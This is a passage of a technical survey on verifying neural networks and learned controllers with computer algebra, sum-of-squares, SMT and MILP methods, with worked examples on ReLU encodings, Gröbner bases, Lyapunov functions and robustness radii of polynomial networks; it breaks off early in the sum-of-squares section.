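# Computer algebra, sum-of-squares, SMT and MILP methods for verifying neural networks and learned controllers

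## What is to be proved, and two small examples

Neural network verification means proving mathematical statements about trained neural networks. Training and testing use only finitely many examples, so they leave open what the network does on other inputs. Verification treats the trained network as a fixed function and looks for a proof that covers a whole set of inputs at once. The demand comes mostly from applications where a network controls something, such as an aircraft, a robot or a power grid. In these applications, the proof is often about the entire control loop, which consists of the network and the system it controls. The term *learned system* covers both a network alone and a loop that contains one. The tools come from two older fields, symbolic algebra and automated reasoning. Symbolic algebra works on polynomial equations and inequalities as exact expressions, while automated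 reasoning searches through cases until it has found a solution or excluded every case.

### From "every input" to a formula without solutions

Write f for the function that the network computes, X for the set of inputs in question and ψ for the property that the output should have. The claim is then

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

or "for every x in X, the output f(x) has property ψ". X usually contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them in turn. Verifiers work on the negation instead, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out:

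∃x ∈ X: ¬ψ(f(x)),

or "for some x in X, the output lacks property ψ". Exactly one of the two formulas is true. A solution of the second is a counterexample, an input that anyone can feed to the network to watch the property fail. If the second formula has no solution, the first is a theorem. Solvers report these outcomes as SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable), so the good news for safety is the word "unsatisfiable".

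Files in VNN-LIB, the field's common format, contain the negated formula. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a file as the question of whether some input satisfies all the listed assertions together. The yearly contest of verifiers follows the same convention (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Negation also swaps "and" with "or". A classifier is right only if the correct class beats all its rivals, but one winning rival is enough for a counterexample, so the file lists the rivals with "or" between them.

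A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe sound but incomplete methods that compute a range certain to contain the network's output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the network may violate the property or the range may be too wide, so the method answers "unknown". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a property holds is NP-complete for the most common kind of network, so complete methods probably take exponential time in the worst case. The contest's scoring shows that the field values soundness more than completeness. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points,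 "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

A *certificate* is an object, such as an algebraic identity or a function, that can be checked to establish the property without repeating the search. When the property is false, a counterexample plays a similar role, since one run of the network confirms it. When the property is true, only some methods produce a certificate. If a solver returns only "unsatisfiable" after hours of computing, the reader has to trust the program.

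### Writing a network in polynomials

A set is *semialgebraic* if it can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Examples include a disc (x² + y² ≤ 1), a box and any finite union of such shapes. Semialgebraic sets are closed under union, intersection and complement (*On the space of coefficients of a Feed Forward Neural Network*, 2021). Verification depends on closure under complement because it ensures that if the allowed outputs form a semialgebraic set, the forbidden ones do too. The negation of a claim can therefore still be written with polynomial equations and inequalities.

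Most networks in this literature use the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. It has a kink and is no polynomial. Its graph is semialgebraic all the same, and Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, build on this fact. The statement y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to

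y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

If y = max(0, x), then y is at least 0, at least x, and equal to one of them, so one factor of the product is zero. Conversely, if the equation and both inequalities hold, then y = 0 or y = x. If y = 0, then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0, so max(0, x) = 0. If y = x, then y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0, so max(0, x) = x. The equation and the inequalities are both needed. At x = 1, the equation alone would allow y = 0, and the inequalities alone would allow y = 5.

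We can describe a whole ReLU network exactly by introducing a variable for each neuron, writing these three conditions for it, and adding the linear equations that connect the layers. A network with 300 ReLUs gives 300 quadratic equations and 600 inequalities, in addition to the linear equations.

Smooth activations such as tanh cannot be treated this way because they satisfy no polynomial equation, so polynomials can only enclose them. One enclosure that Detailleur and colleagues give for y = tanh(x) is −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 together with y(x − y) ≥ 0. At x = 1, these constraints allow every y from 0 to 1, although the true value is about 0.76. Because the enclosure contains the true graph, a property proved for the enclosure also holds for the network, but a counterexample may not, since it may use a value of y other than tanh(x).

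### Properties of a network on its own

*Local robustness* concerns a classifier near one chosen input x₀. Suppose that the network computes a score for each class and that c, the correct class of x₀, has the highest. The classifier is robust at x₀ with radius δ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ and every class i ≠ c: f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the formula allows every pixel to shift by up to δ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a final linear layer that computes the differences f_c − f_i, so robustness can be checked from the signs of the outputs. Whether a network is robust also depends on δ. At one test point of an aircraft-advisory network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025.

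An *input-output rule* has the form that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives for safety properties in general:

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and computes a score for each of five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved, among other rules, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Ten such properties, applied across the 45 networks, still accounted for 186 problems in the 2026 contest.

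Robustness is a special case of an input-output rule in which D_in is a small cube. Writing a general input-output rule requires someone who can state, in physical units, which outputs are right over a whole region. Robustness requires only one labelled example and a radius, which is why it is popular for image classifiers, where nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a stop sign.

### Example A: two ReLUs and a sum

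The first example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output s:

y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(−x), s = y₁ + y₂.

The claim is an input-output rule: for every x in [−1, 1], s ≤ 1. It leaves no slack, since x = 1 gives y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0 and s = 1. With the polynomial description of ReLU, the negated claim becomes a system in the unknowns x, y₁, y₂ and s:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁(y₁ − x) = 0
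- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ −x, y₂(y₂ + x) = 0
- s = y₁ + y₂ and s > 1

To prove the claim is to show that no four real numbers satisfy all of this together.

### Stability and safety of a closed loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the state on which it bases the next. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let the network π choose the control input u = π(x). The closed loop is a rule for the next state, x⁺ = g(x), in discrete time, or a differential equation, dx/dt = g(x), in continuous time. Here g combines the physics of the machine (the *plant*) with the network.

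The properties to be proved now concern entire runs. An equilibrium x*, a state in which the loop rests, is asymptotically stable if runs that start close to it stay close and converge to it. Safety means that a set is invariant. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Zhang, Kazma and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as safe if a run that starts in the safe set remains there for all time. Both properties involve infinitely many moments, whereas the formulas above involve a single evaluation of f. Control theory therefore uses an auxiliary function of the state. If this function changes in the right direction at every state, a proof on paper extends the result to all later times.

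For stability this is a *Lyapunov function* V, comparable to an energy. It is zero at x*, positive at every other state, and decreases along all runs. For safety it is a *barrier function* b, with b ≥ 0 at all starting states and b < 0 at all unsafe ones, and no run may cross from b ≥ 0 to b < 0. The conditions on how V and b change are as follows.

| | Continuous time, dx/dt = g(x) | Discrete time, x⁺ = g(x) |
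|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function, for x ≠ x* | ∇V(x) · g(x) < 0 | V(g(x)) < V(x) |
| Barrier function, where b(x) ≥ 0 | ∇b(x) · g(x) ≥ −αb(x), with α > 0 | b(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)b(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1 |

Here ∇V(x) · g(x) is the rate at which V changes along a run. In the continuous-time barrier condition, the right-hand side is zero at the edge b = 0, so b cannot decrease there. Further inside the set, b may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks to zero as the run approaches the edge. A discrete-time run can jump over the edge from well inside the set. The discrete condition rules this out because b(x) ≥ 0 makes the right-hand side nonnegative, which gives b(g(x)) ≥ 0. By induction, a run that starts in the set stays in it.

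The Lyapunov conditions have a trap, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Verifiers usually examine a box B of states, and V may decrease everywhere in B while a run leaves the box and meets states that nobody has examined. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to the part of B where V(x) < ρ, for some threshold ρ. In discrete time the formula to prove becomes

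for every x ∈ B: (V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

With κ > 0, V must shrink by a fixed fraction at each step. A step from the restricted region then lands in B with a smaller value of V, so the run stays in that region.

Counterexamples are less conclusive here than in robustness verification, where an input that violates the claim exposes a fault in the network. A state at which V fails to decrease shows only that V was a bad choice. The loop may still be stable, and a different function may prove it.

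### Example B: a cubic plant with a learned control law

The second example has one state x and the plant dx/dt = x³ + u. Without control, the cubic term drives every nonzero state away from 0. Suppose that training has produced the control law u = −2x. Two ReLUs are enough to represent it exactly, as −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), and the running example of Katz and colleagues is a network of this kind, whose output always equals its input. The closed loop is

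dx/dt = x³ − 2x,

with an equilibrium at 0. The candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = x², which is 0 at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2x · (x³ − 2x) = 2x⁴ − 4x².

The proof must still show that the derivative of V, 2x⁴ − 4x², is negative for 0 < |x| ≤ 1. The point x = 0 is excluded because the derivative is zero there. An outer limit is also needed, because at x = 2 the derivative is 32 − 16 = 16 and V grows. The interval [−1, 1] is exactly the set where V ≤ 1, which avoids the problem with the box, so a proof would show that runs starting in this interval never leave it and converge to 0. The negated claim is the system x² > 0, x² ≤ 1 and 2x⁴ − 4x² ≥ 0 in the single unknown x.

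### The families of method

Computer algebra rewrites polynomial equations exactly, without rounding. Its central tool is the *Gröbner basis*, a rewritten list of equations that lets one check by division whether another equation follows algebraically. An equation that holds for all outputs of a network, or throughout a run, is a *polynomial invariant*. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) applies this algebra to a whole architecture. It fixes the input data and the pattern of active neurons, and studies which polynomial equations the outputs satisfy for all weights. The basic method does not handle inequalities such as y ≥ 0.

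*Sum-of-squares* methods are well suited to proving inequalities. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and a similar identity that includes the constraints can show that a set of violations is empty. A *semidefinite program*, a convex optimization problem over matrices, finds the squares, and the resulting identity is a certificate. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses this approach for polynomial plants with ReLU controllers, where polynomials describe the closed loop exactly.

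An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. It combines a search over true-or-false choices, such as whether a given ReLU is active, with a procedure for the arithmetic constraints that remain after each choice. Reluplex is an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. Control engineers use the general-purpose solvers Z3 and dReal.

*Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU is active, and the solver searches for the worst output the network can produce.

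*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer, from the input to the output. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors, but it is incomplete on its own. *Branch-and-bound* addresses this by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose and computing new bounds for each part.

The usual division of this field into computer algebra and SMT is loose. SMT solvers run algebraic procedures internally when a formula multiplies variables together. Zhang and colleagues use sums of squares for polynomial barrier functions and SMT for neural ones, within one framework. VNN-LIB began as a subset of the input language of SMT solvers, but α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, fits neither category. It combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

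## Gröbner bases, polynomial invariants and polynomial networks

The negated claims of Examples A and B contain equations and inequalities, but computer algebra works only on the equations. Given a Gröbner basis for these equations, a form of long division determines whether another equation follows from them.

### Ideals and division

Two rules are enough to derive new equations from old ones. If u = 0 and v = 0, then u + v = 0. If u = 0, then wu = 0 for every polynomial w. Starting from f₁ = 0, …, fᵣ = 0, these rules produce exactly the polynomials of the form

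h₁f₁ + … + hᵣfᵣ,

where the h's are arbitrary polynomials. The set of all such sums is the *ideal* generated by f₁, …, fᵣ. Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024), in *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs*, liken the generators to axioms and the ideal to everything that follows from them. To show that g = 0 follows, it is enough to write down the multipliers h. They form a certificate, since anyone can multiply out the sum and compare it with g.

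Example A has three equations, given by

f₁ = y₁² − xy₁, f₂ = y₂² + xy₂, f₃ = s − y₁ − y₂.

One consequence is s³ = x²s. The certificate, with s standing for y₁ + y₂, is

s³ − x²s = (y₁ + 3y₂ + x)·f₁ + (3y₁ + y₂ − x)·f₂.

Checking this takes a few lines of school algebra. It is harder to find the multipliers, or even to guess that s³ − x²s is the polynomial to look for.

Long division in one variable always cancels the highest power first. With several variables, a *monomial order* defines "highest". It ranks all products of variables so that 1 comes last and multiplying two products by a third never reverses their ranking. The lexicographic order with y₂ > y₁ > s > x compares the powers of y₂ first, then those of y₁, and so on, so y₁ ranks above s¹⁰⁰. Degree orders compare the total degree first. The top-ranked monomial of a polynomial is its *leading monomial*. To divide g by a list of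 polynomials, one finds a term of g that is a multiple of the leading monomial of some polynomial in the list, subtracts a multiple of that polynomial to cancel the term, and repeats with the result until no such term is left. The final result is the remainder.

A remainder of zero proves that g is in the ideal, but a nonzero remainder does not generally prove that g is outside it. In Example A, with the lexicographic order above, the leading monomials of f₁, f₂ and f₃ are y₁², y₂² and y₂. None of them divides s³ or x²s, so division leaves s³ − x²s unchanged, even though the certificate shows that it is in the ideal.

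### Buchberger's algorithm and elimination

A *Gröbner basis* is a list of generators for which this failure cannot occur. Every polynomial has exactly one remainder on division by the list, and that remainder is zero exactly when the polynomial belongs to the ideal. Buchberger's algorithm turns any list of generators into such a basis. It takes two polynomials from the list, multiplies each by just enough to make their leading terms equal, and subtracts, which cancels those terms and leaves a lower-ranked consequence. The algorithm then divides this difference by the current list and adds any nonzero remainder to the list. It stops when every pair gives a remainder of zero.

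On Example A the run is short.

1. Pairing f₂ with f₃ amounts to putting y₂ = s − y₁ into f₂. After division by f₁, the new polynomial 2sy₁ − s² − xs remains.
2. Pairing f₁ with the new polynomial gives s²y₁ − xsy₁. Division replaces each sy₁ by (s² + xs)/2 and leaves (s³ − x²s)/2.
3. All remaining pairs give zero.

The basis therefore consists of y₂ + y₁ − s, y₁² − xy₁, 2sy₁ − s² − xs and s³ − x²s. (The algorithm keeps f₂ as well, but the others make it redundant.)

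Only the last of these contains neither y₁ nor y₂. This is because, in a lexicographic order, the basis polynomials that contain only the lower-ranked variables generate every consequence involving only those variables. Using a Gröbner basis this way is called *elimination*. Here it removes the hidden neurons and leaves a polynomial invariant, s³ = x²s, that relates the network's output directly to its input.

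### What the invariant proves, and what it cannot prove

The invariant implies the original claim, s ≤ 1 on [−1, 1]. If s = 0, the claim holds. If s ≠ 0, dividing by s gives s² = x² ≤ 1, so s ≤ 1. Computer algebra can handle the case s ≠ 0 by *saturation*, which adds the equation 1 − Ys = 0 with a new variable Y to exclude s = 0, then eliminates Y to obtain s² = x². This method does not cover the last step, from s² ≤ 1 to s ≤ 1, which uses the order of the real numbers.

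The claim s ≥ x is true because the network computes s = |x|, but the invariant does not prove it. The invariant factors as s(s − x)(s + x) = 0, so at x = 1 it allows s = 0 and s = −1 as well as the correct value s = 1. The equations alone do not exclude the false branches s = 0 and s = −|x|. The full description of the network also includes the inequalities y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ −x, which together exclude them.

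No other choice of polynomial equations would help, because any equation that holds for s = |x| also holds for s = −|x|. Suppose that a polynomial p(x, s) is zero at every point of the graph s = |x|. Then p(x, x) = 0 for all x ≥ 0. A polynomial in one variable with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so p(x, x) = 0 for all x. The same argument shows that p(x, −x) = 0 for all x, so p is also zero on the graph s = −|x|. The strongest equation available is therefore s² = x². Writing y₁ ≥ 0 as the equation y₁ = t² also fails, because Gröbner bases take complex solutions into account. Every complex number is a square, so the equation does not restrict y₁.

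ReLU returns the larger of zero and its input, but polynomial equations specify only that the output equals one of the two. Reasoning about which is larger requires certificates for inequalities, such as sums of squares, or cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an exact but computationally intensive procedure that some SMT solvers implement.

### Equations that hold throughout a run

For a closed loop, the useful equations are those that stay true over time. Let the state follow dx/dt = g(x), where g is a polynomial, and let p be a polynomial in the state. Along a run, p changes at the rate ∇p · g. If this derivative lies in the ideal generated by p, it equals qp for some polynomial q. The value of p at time t is then its starting value times an exponential factor, so if p starts at zero, it remains zero. Several polynomials that all start at zero remain zero if each derivative lies in the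 ideal they generate together, which can be decided using a Gröbner basis.

In Example B, where dx/dt = x³ − 2x, the polynomial p = x² − 2 has derivative 2x(x³ − 2x) = 2x²(x² − 2) along trajectories, which is a multiple of p. So x² = 2 is an invariant, consisting of the loop's two nonzero equilibria, ±√2. It doesn't show which way trajectories between them move.

A frictionless mass on a spring shows how a small controller error can break such equations. With position x and velocity y, the motion is dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x. The derivative of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so this quantity, in effect the energy, stays constant. Suppose a trained controller acts on the mass and should output no force, but outputs −0.001y. Then dy/dt = −x − 0.001y, and the derivative of x² + y² becomes −0.002y². For c > 0, this is not a multiple of x² + y² − c, and the equation x² + y² = c does fail, with about half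 the energy gone after 700 units of time. The inequality x² + y² ≤ c still holds because −0.002y² is never positive.

Trained coefficients are close to their ideal values but almost never equal to them. An invariant equation requires terms to cancel exactly, so it will rarely hold in a loop with a learned controller. For most learned controllers, the realistic targets are inequalities, such as the Lyapunov and barrier conditions.

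### The cost

In the worst case, the time to compute a Gröbner basis can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, because the basis itself can become that large (Mayr and Meyer, 1982, cited by Kaufmann and Berthomieu). A function such as 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion at n = 5. Typical cases are much milder, but they depend heavily on the monomial order. Degree orders usually need far less computation than the lexicographic order used for elimination, so programs often compute a basis in a degree order and then convert it.

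Fukasaku, Kabata and Okuno (2025), in *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization*, measured how much computation Gröbner bases require for about the smallest ReLU network worth studying, with one input, two hidden neurons and five data points. They listed every local minimum of the training error rather than verifying a property, so their unknowns were the weights. If one fixes whether each neuron is active at each data point, the minima solve a system of polynomial equations. Two neurons and five points allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such patterns. Each pattern needed its own Gröbner basis, and the borders between patterns needed more. The search found one curve of minima and eight isolated ones. One of the border systems produced a polynomial of degree 32 in a single unknown. A third neuron would raise the number of patterns to 32,768, and Fukasaku and colleagues judge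 that even one basis would then be prohibitively difficult to compute.

Verification is easier in one respect. Because the weights are fixed, a ReLU network is linear within one activation pattern, and ordinary linear algebra can replace a Gröbner basis, but the number of patterns still grows exponentially.

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* derives its equations for a whole architecture mainly from limits on matrix rank. For example, when only one hidden neuron is active in a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, the network multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix M of rank at most 1, so m₁₁m₂₂ − m₁₂m₂₁ = 0 whatever the weights are. The paper suggests that verifiers could use such equations to describe the possible outputs more tightly than boxes or convex sets do. For a single trained network the gain is probably small, because the weights,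 and hence M, are already known. The equations look more useful for claims about every network with a given architecture.

### Arithmetic circuits

Gröbner bases have had their largest successes in verification on digital circuits. Brickenstein, Dreyer and colleagues (2008), in *New developments in the theory of Gröbner bases*, already worked with two encodings, one for whole machine words with arithmetic modulo 2ⁿ and one for single bits. Recent tools use a variable for each bit and integer coefficients. A gate that computes "a and b" becomes g − ab = 0, a negated input a becomes 1 − a, and each input bit satisfies a² − a = 0. For a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, the specification is the single polynomial

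Σ 2ⁱsᵢ − (Σ 2ⁱaᵢ)(Σ 2ⁱbᵢ),

where the sᵢ are the output bits. The circuit is correct exactly if this polynomial lies in the ideal of the gates. Unlike the ReLU equations, these lose nothing: a bit is 0 or 1, and a² − a = 0 has no other solutions.

The basis also needs no computation. If every gate's output ranks above its inputs in the variable order, the leading monomials of the gate polynomials are different single variables, so Buchberger's algorithm adds no polynomials. Division then means replacing each gate's output by its formula, from the outputs of the circuit back to its inputs. But the intermediate results can exceed a million monomials for a 16-bit multiplier.

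Kaufmann and Berthomieu avoid this growth by using a degree order. They replace the products in the specification with new variables, which makes it linear, and prove that verification then needs only the linear polynomials in the basis. The basis for a 2-bit multiplier has 52 polynomials. Thirteen are linear, and the proof uses seven of them. Computing a basis for a whole large circuit is infeasible, so their program computes many small ones for parts of it. It verified all 15 multipliers in a set optimized by a synthesis tool, each in under four minutes. The largest had 128-bit inputs and about 130,000 gates. The program verified only 29 of 192 conventionally designed multipliers with 64-bit inputs, running out of memory on 106 and out of time on 57. Two older tools verified all 192 but failed on some of the optimized circuits.

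In *Avoiding Big Integers*, Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) report the first tool in their comparison that solves all 207 circuits in both sets within five minutes each. It simulates part of the circuit on sample inputs, guesses linear relations that fit the samples, and proves each guess with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a true/false formula can be satisfied. If this becomes too slow, it falls back on ordinary substitution. The tool solved 98 circuits with linear relations alone and 79 with substitution alone. It also avoids the coefficients of a 64-bit specification, which reach 2¹²⁷, by calculating modulo eight small primes. A number that is divisible by all eight and smaller than their product must be zero.

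This technique looks applicable to quantized neural networks, whose weights and activations are small integers and whose hardware consists of such multipliers and adders. Even ReLU can be written as equations on bits. If σ is the sign bit of a number and xᵢ are its other bits, the corresponding output bits are (1 − σ)xᵢ, where σ records whether the number is negative. However, there seems to be no published application to a quantized network, and Hofstadler and colleagues, like Kaufmann and Berthomieu, test only multipliers. One likely obstacle is the specification. A multiplier's correct output has a short formula, against which most terms cancel during division, but a property such as "class c keeps the highest score on this box" has no such formula.

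### Robustness as a distance

Another way to avoid the difficulties with ReLU is to replace it with a polynomial activation function. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks whose activation function is a power such as t² or t³. Each class score is then a single polynomial in the input, without branches.

Let ξ be a test input that the network assigns to class c. For another class c′, the two scores are equal on the surface B(x) = 0, where B = f_c − f_c′. The prediction is constant within radius ε of ξ if every such surface is farther than ε from ξ, so robustness can be verified by computing distances. These distances are Euclidean, whereas the usual robustness formula limits the change in each coordinate. To cover changes of up to δ in each of n coordinates, the Euclidean radius must be δ√n, which is 28δ for a 784-pixel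 image.

Strictly speaking, only those ties count at which c and c′ beat all other classes. Alexandr and colleagues prove that one can ignore this restriction. If some third class won at the nearest tie, then its score would have overtaken that of c somewhere on the straight line from ξ, at a tie that is even nearer. Without the restriction, the problem for each rival class has n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, however many classes there are:

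B(x) = 0, x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0.

The second line requires the segment from ξ to x to be perpendicular to the surface, with λ as an auxiliary unknown. The solutions are the *critical points* of the distance, which include the nearest point and usually farthest points and others in between. The method computes all of them, discards those with complex coordinates, and takes the shortest remaining distance.

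As a worked case, let the score of class 1 be the constant 4 and that of class 2 be x₁² + 4x₂², which two squaring neurons compute exactly. The boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4. From the origin, the second line becomes

x₁(1 + 2λ) = 0, x₂(1 + 8λ) = 0.

The coordinates cannot both be zero, because the origin is not on the ellipse. They cannot both be nonzero, because λ would then need two different values. If x₁ = 0, then x₂ = ±1, and if x₂ = 0, then x₁ = ±2. The four critical points are therefore (0, ±1) and (±2, 0), at distances 1 and 2 from the origin. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 1, so the classifier assigns class 1 to every input less than 1 from the origin.

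For almost any point ξ, the circle x₁² + x₂² = 4 has two critical points, the near and far ends of the diameter through ξ. For ξ = (1, 0), they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3. If ξ is the centre, every point of the circle is critical.

### The Euclidean distance degree

Almost every test input has the same number of critical points, counting complex ones. This number is the *Euclidean distance degree* (ED degree) of the boundary, which is 4 for the ellipse and 2 for the circle. The number of real critical points varies with the input. For the input (10, 0), the ellipse has two real critical points, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and two complex ones. Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree as a solver-independent measure of how hard a network is to verify.

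For one hidden layer of h neurons with activation tᵈ, n inputs and weights in general position, the ED degree is

d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h.

With d = 2, the formula gives 2m. With d = 3, it gives 3(2ᵐ − 1), which is 9 for m = 2, 21 for m = 3 and 45 for m = 4. If s hidden layers all have at least n neurons, the formula holds with dˢ replacing d and n replacing m. For eight inputs, one quadratic layer gives 16, one cubic layer 765 and two quadratic layers 13,120. For 784 inputs and an equally wide layer, the quadratic network has an ED degree of 1,568 and the cubic one about 3 × 10²³⁶. Exact verification by this method is therefore plausible for a single quadratic layer of realistic size but infeasible for almost anything larger.

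Narrow layers make verification easier by reducing the Euclidean distance degree, the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic input to the decision boundary. For two quadratic layers on three inputs, this degree is 52 if both layers are wide, 36 if the first has three neurons and the second has two, and 12 if the second has only one.

Most critical points are complex. For random networks of infinite width with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs n, the expected number of real critical points grows at most like d^(n/2), while the total grows like dⁿ. The solver must still compute all of them because it cannot identify the real ones in advance.

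### Weights that make verification cheaper

The *parameter discriminant* is the set of weights for which the ED degree drops. With two inputs and one quadratic layer, the boundary is a conic section. The ED degree is 4 for hyperbolas and non-circular ellipses, and the discriminant has three parts: parabolas (ED degree 3), circles (2), and degenerate conics such as a pair of crossing lines (at most 2). More generally, let B(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c with a symmetric matrix A. If A is invertible and the boundary is smooth, the ED degree is twice the number of distinct eigenvalues of A. For example, an ellipse with eigenvalues 1 and 4 has ED degree 4, and a circle, whose two eigenvalues are equal, has ED degree 2.

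Ordinary training will almost never reach such weights exactly, but a penalty can push it towards them. In a tiny experiment, Alexandr and colleagues trained a quadratic network on the XOR problem, in which diagonally opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. To make the network easier to verify, they added a penalty that is zero when the conic is degenerate. The boundary moved towards two crossing lines, for which the ED degree is 2 instead of 4.

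### Homotopy continuation and its reliability

To find all critical points, Alexandr and colleagues use *homotopy continuation*. One starts from a system G(z) = 0 whose solutions are known, here with z = (x, λ), and deforms it gradually into the system F(z) = 0 that one wants to solve:

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z), with t running from 0 to 1.

The known solutions move as t grows, and the program follows each one by predicting its next position along the tangent and correcting the prediction with Newton's method. For example, the three roots of x³ = 1 move to the roots of x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, which are 2 and 1 ± √3i. A random complex number γ ensures, with probability one, that no two paths collide on the way.

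Alexandr and colleagues tested the method on networks with eight inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of six or ten neurons. They had trained the networks to misclassify 80 planted points, each just inside the permitted radius of a test input. The verifier correctly did not certify any of these 80 inputs. It also rejected between 20 and 60 percent of the inputs without a planted point, depending on the configuration. Verification took less than 0.06 seconds per input with quadratic activations and about 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubic ones. The cubic networks with six neurons took longer than those with ten, although their ED degree according to the formula is lower (189 against 765). At this scale, the ED degree alone evidently does not predict the running time.

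Alexandr and colleagues call the certification exact. The equations are exact, but the program tracks paths in floating-point arithmetic and uses a tolerance to decide which solutions count as real. If it loses the path to the nearest point, it reports a radius that is too large, which is unsafe.

The published algorithm can also miss the nearest boundary point if ∇B = 0 there. The curve x₂² = x₁³ has a sharp tip at the origin, which is its nearest point to (−1, 0), at distance 1. The tip does not satisfy the critical equations because the gradient is zero there, and no other real point satisfies them. The algorithm therefore leaves the distance at infinity and certifies every radius. A cubic network can represent this boundary exactly. Training from random initialization is very unlikely to produce it, but a sound implementation would have to check for such points separately.

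### Self-attention

The last experiments concern a simplified form of attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions in a text. *Lightning self-attention* omits the usual softmax normalization and computes

φ(X) = VX(XᵀAX),

where the t columns of X are the input tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and V and A are weight matrices. Every output is a cubic polynomial in the N = dt input numbers. Alexandr and colleagues added a linear layer with two outputs, chose random weights, and counted the critical points for many combinations of t, d, the rank of A and the number of rows of V.

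| Input numbers N | ED degree of a generic cubic | Smallest found for attention | Largest found for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 7 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 7 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 7 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 7 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 7 | 1,155 |

Attention boundaries are thus simpler than general cubic surfaces, and in these tests the gap widened as N grew. Token size affects the count more than the number of tokens does. Among the cases with ten input numbers, five tokens of size 2 gave at most 117 critical points, while two tokens of size 5 gave up to 1,155. Low rank keeps the count small. If A has rank 1 and V has a single row, the ED degree is 12 for a single token of any size above 1, because the boundary depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.

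These counts are numerical and could in principle be too low, because the program starts from one constructed solution, varies the weights and the test point along closed loops to find others, and stops when no new ones appear. The experiment is also weak evidence about transformers in use, which have softmax, many layers and thousands of numbers per token. Even in the favourable cases, the largest counts more than double from N = 8 to N = 10.

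Robustness can also be treated as a distance for ReLU networks, as Alexandr and colleagues briefly discuss. Within a region of inputs that activate the same neurons, the scores are linear and the boundary is flat, so its ED degree is 1. If Example A had its boundary at s = 1, the regions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 would each contain one boundary point, at x = 1 and x = −1 respectively. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, so although the algebra in each region is trivial, a practical verifier has to rule out most regions without visiting them one by one.

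## Sum-of-squares certificates for networks and neural controllers

Polynomial equations alone could not prove that the network of Example A satisfies s ≥ x. If the proof may also use inequalities, it takes one line:

s − x = (y₁ − x) + y₂.

The description of ReLU makes both terms on the right nonnegative, so this identity is a certificate for s ≥ x.

The original claim, s ≤ 1 on [−1, 1], needs one more ingredient. Squares are never negative, so a proof may add them freely:

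2(1 − s) = (1 − s)² + (1 − x²) + (x − y₁ + y₂)² − 2(y₁² − xy₁) − 2(y₂² + xy₂).

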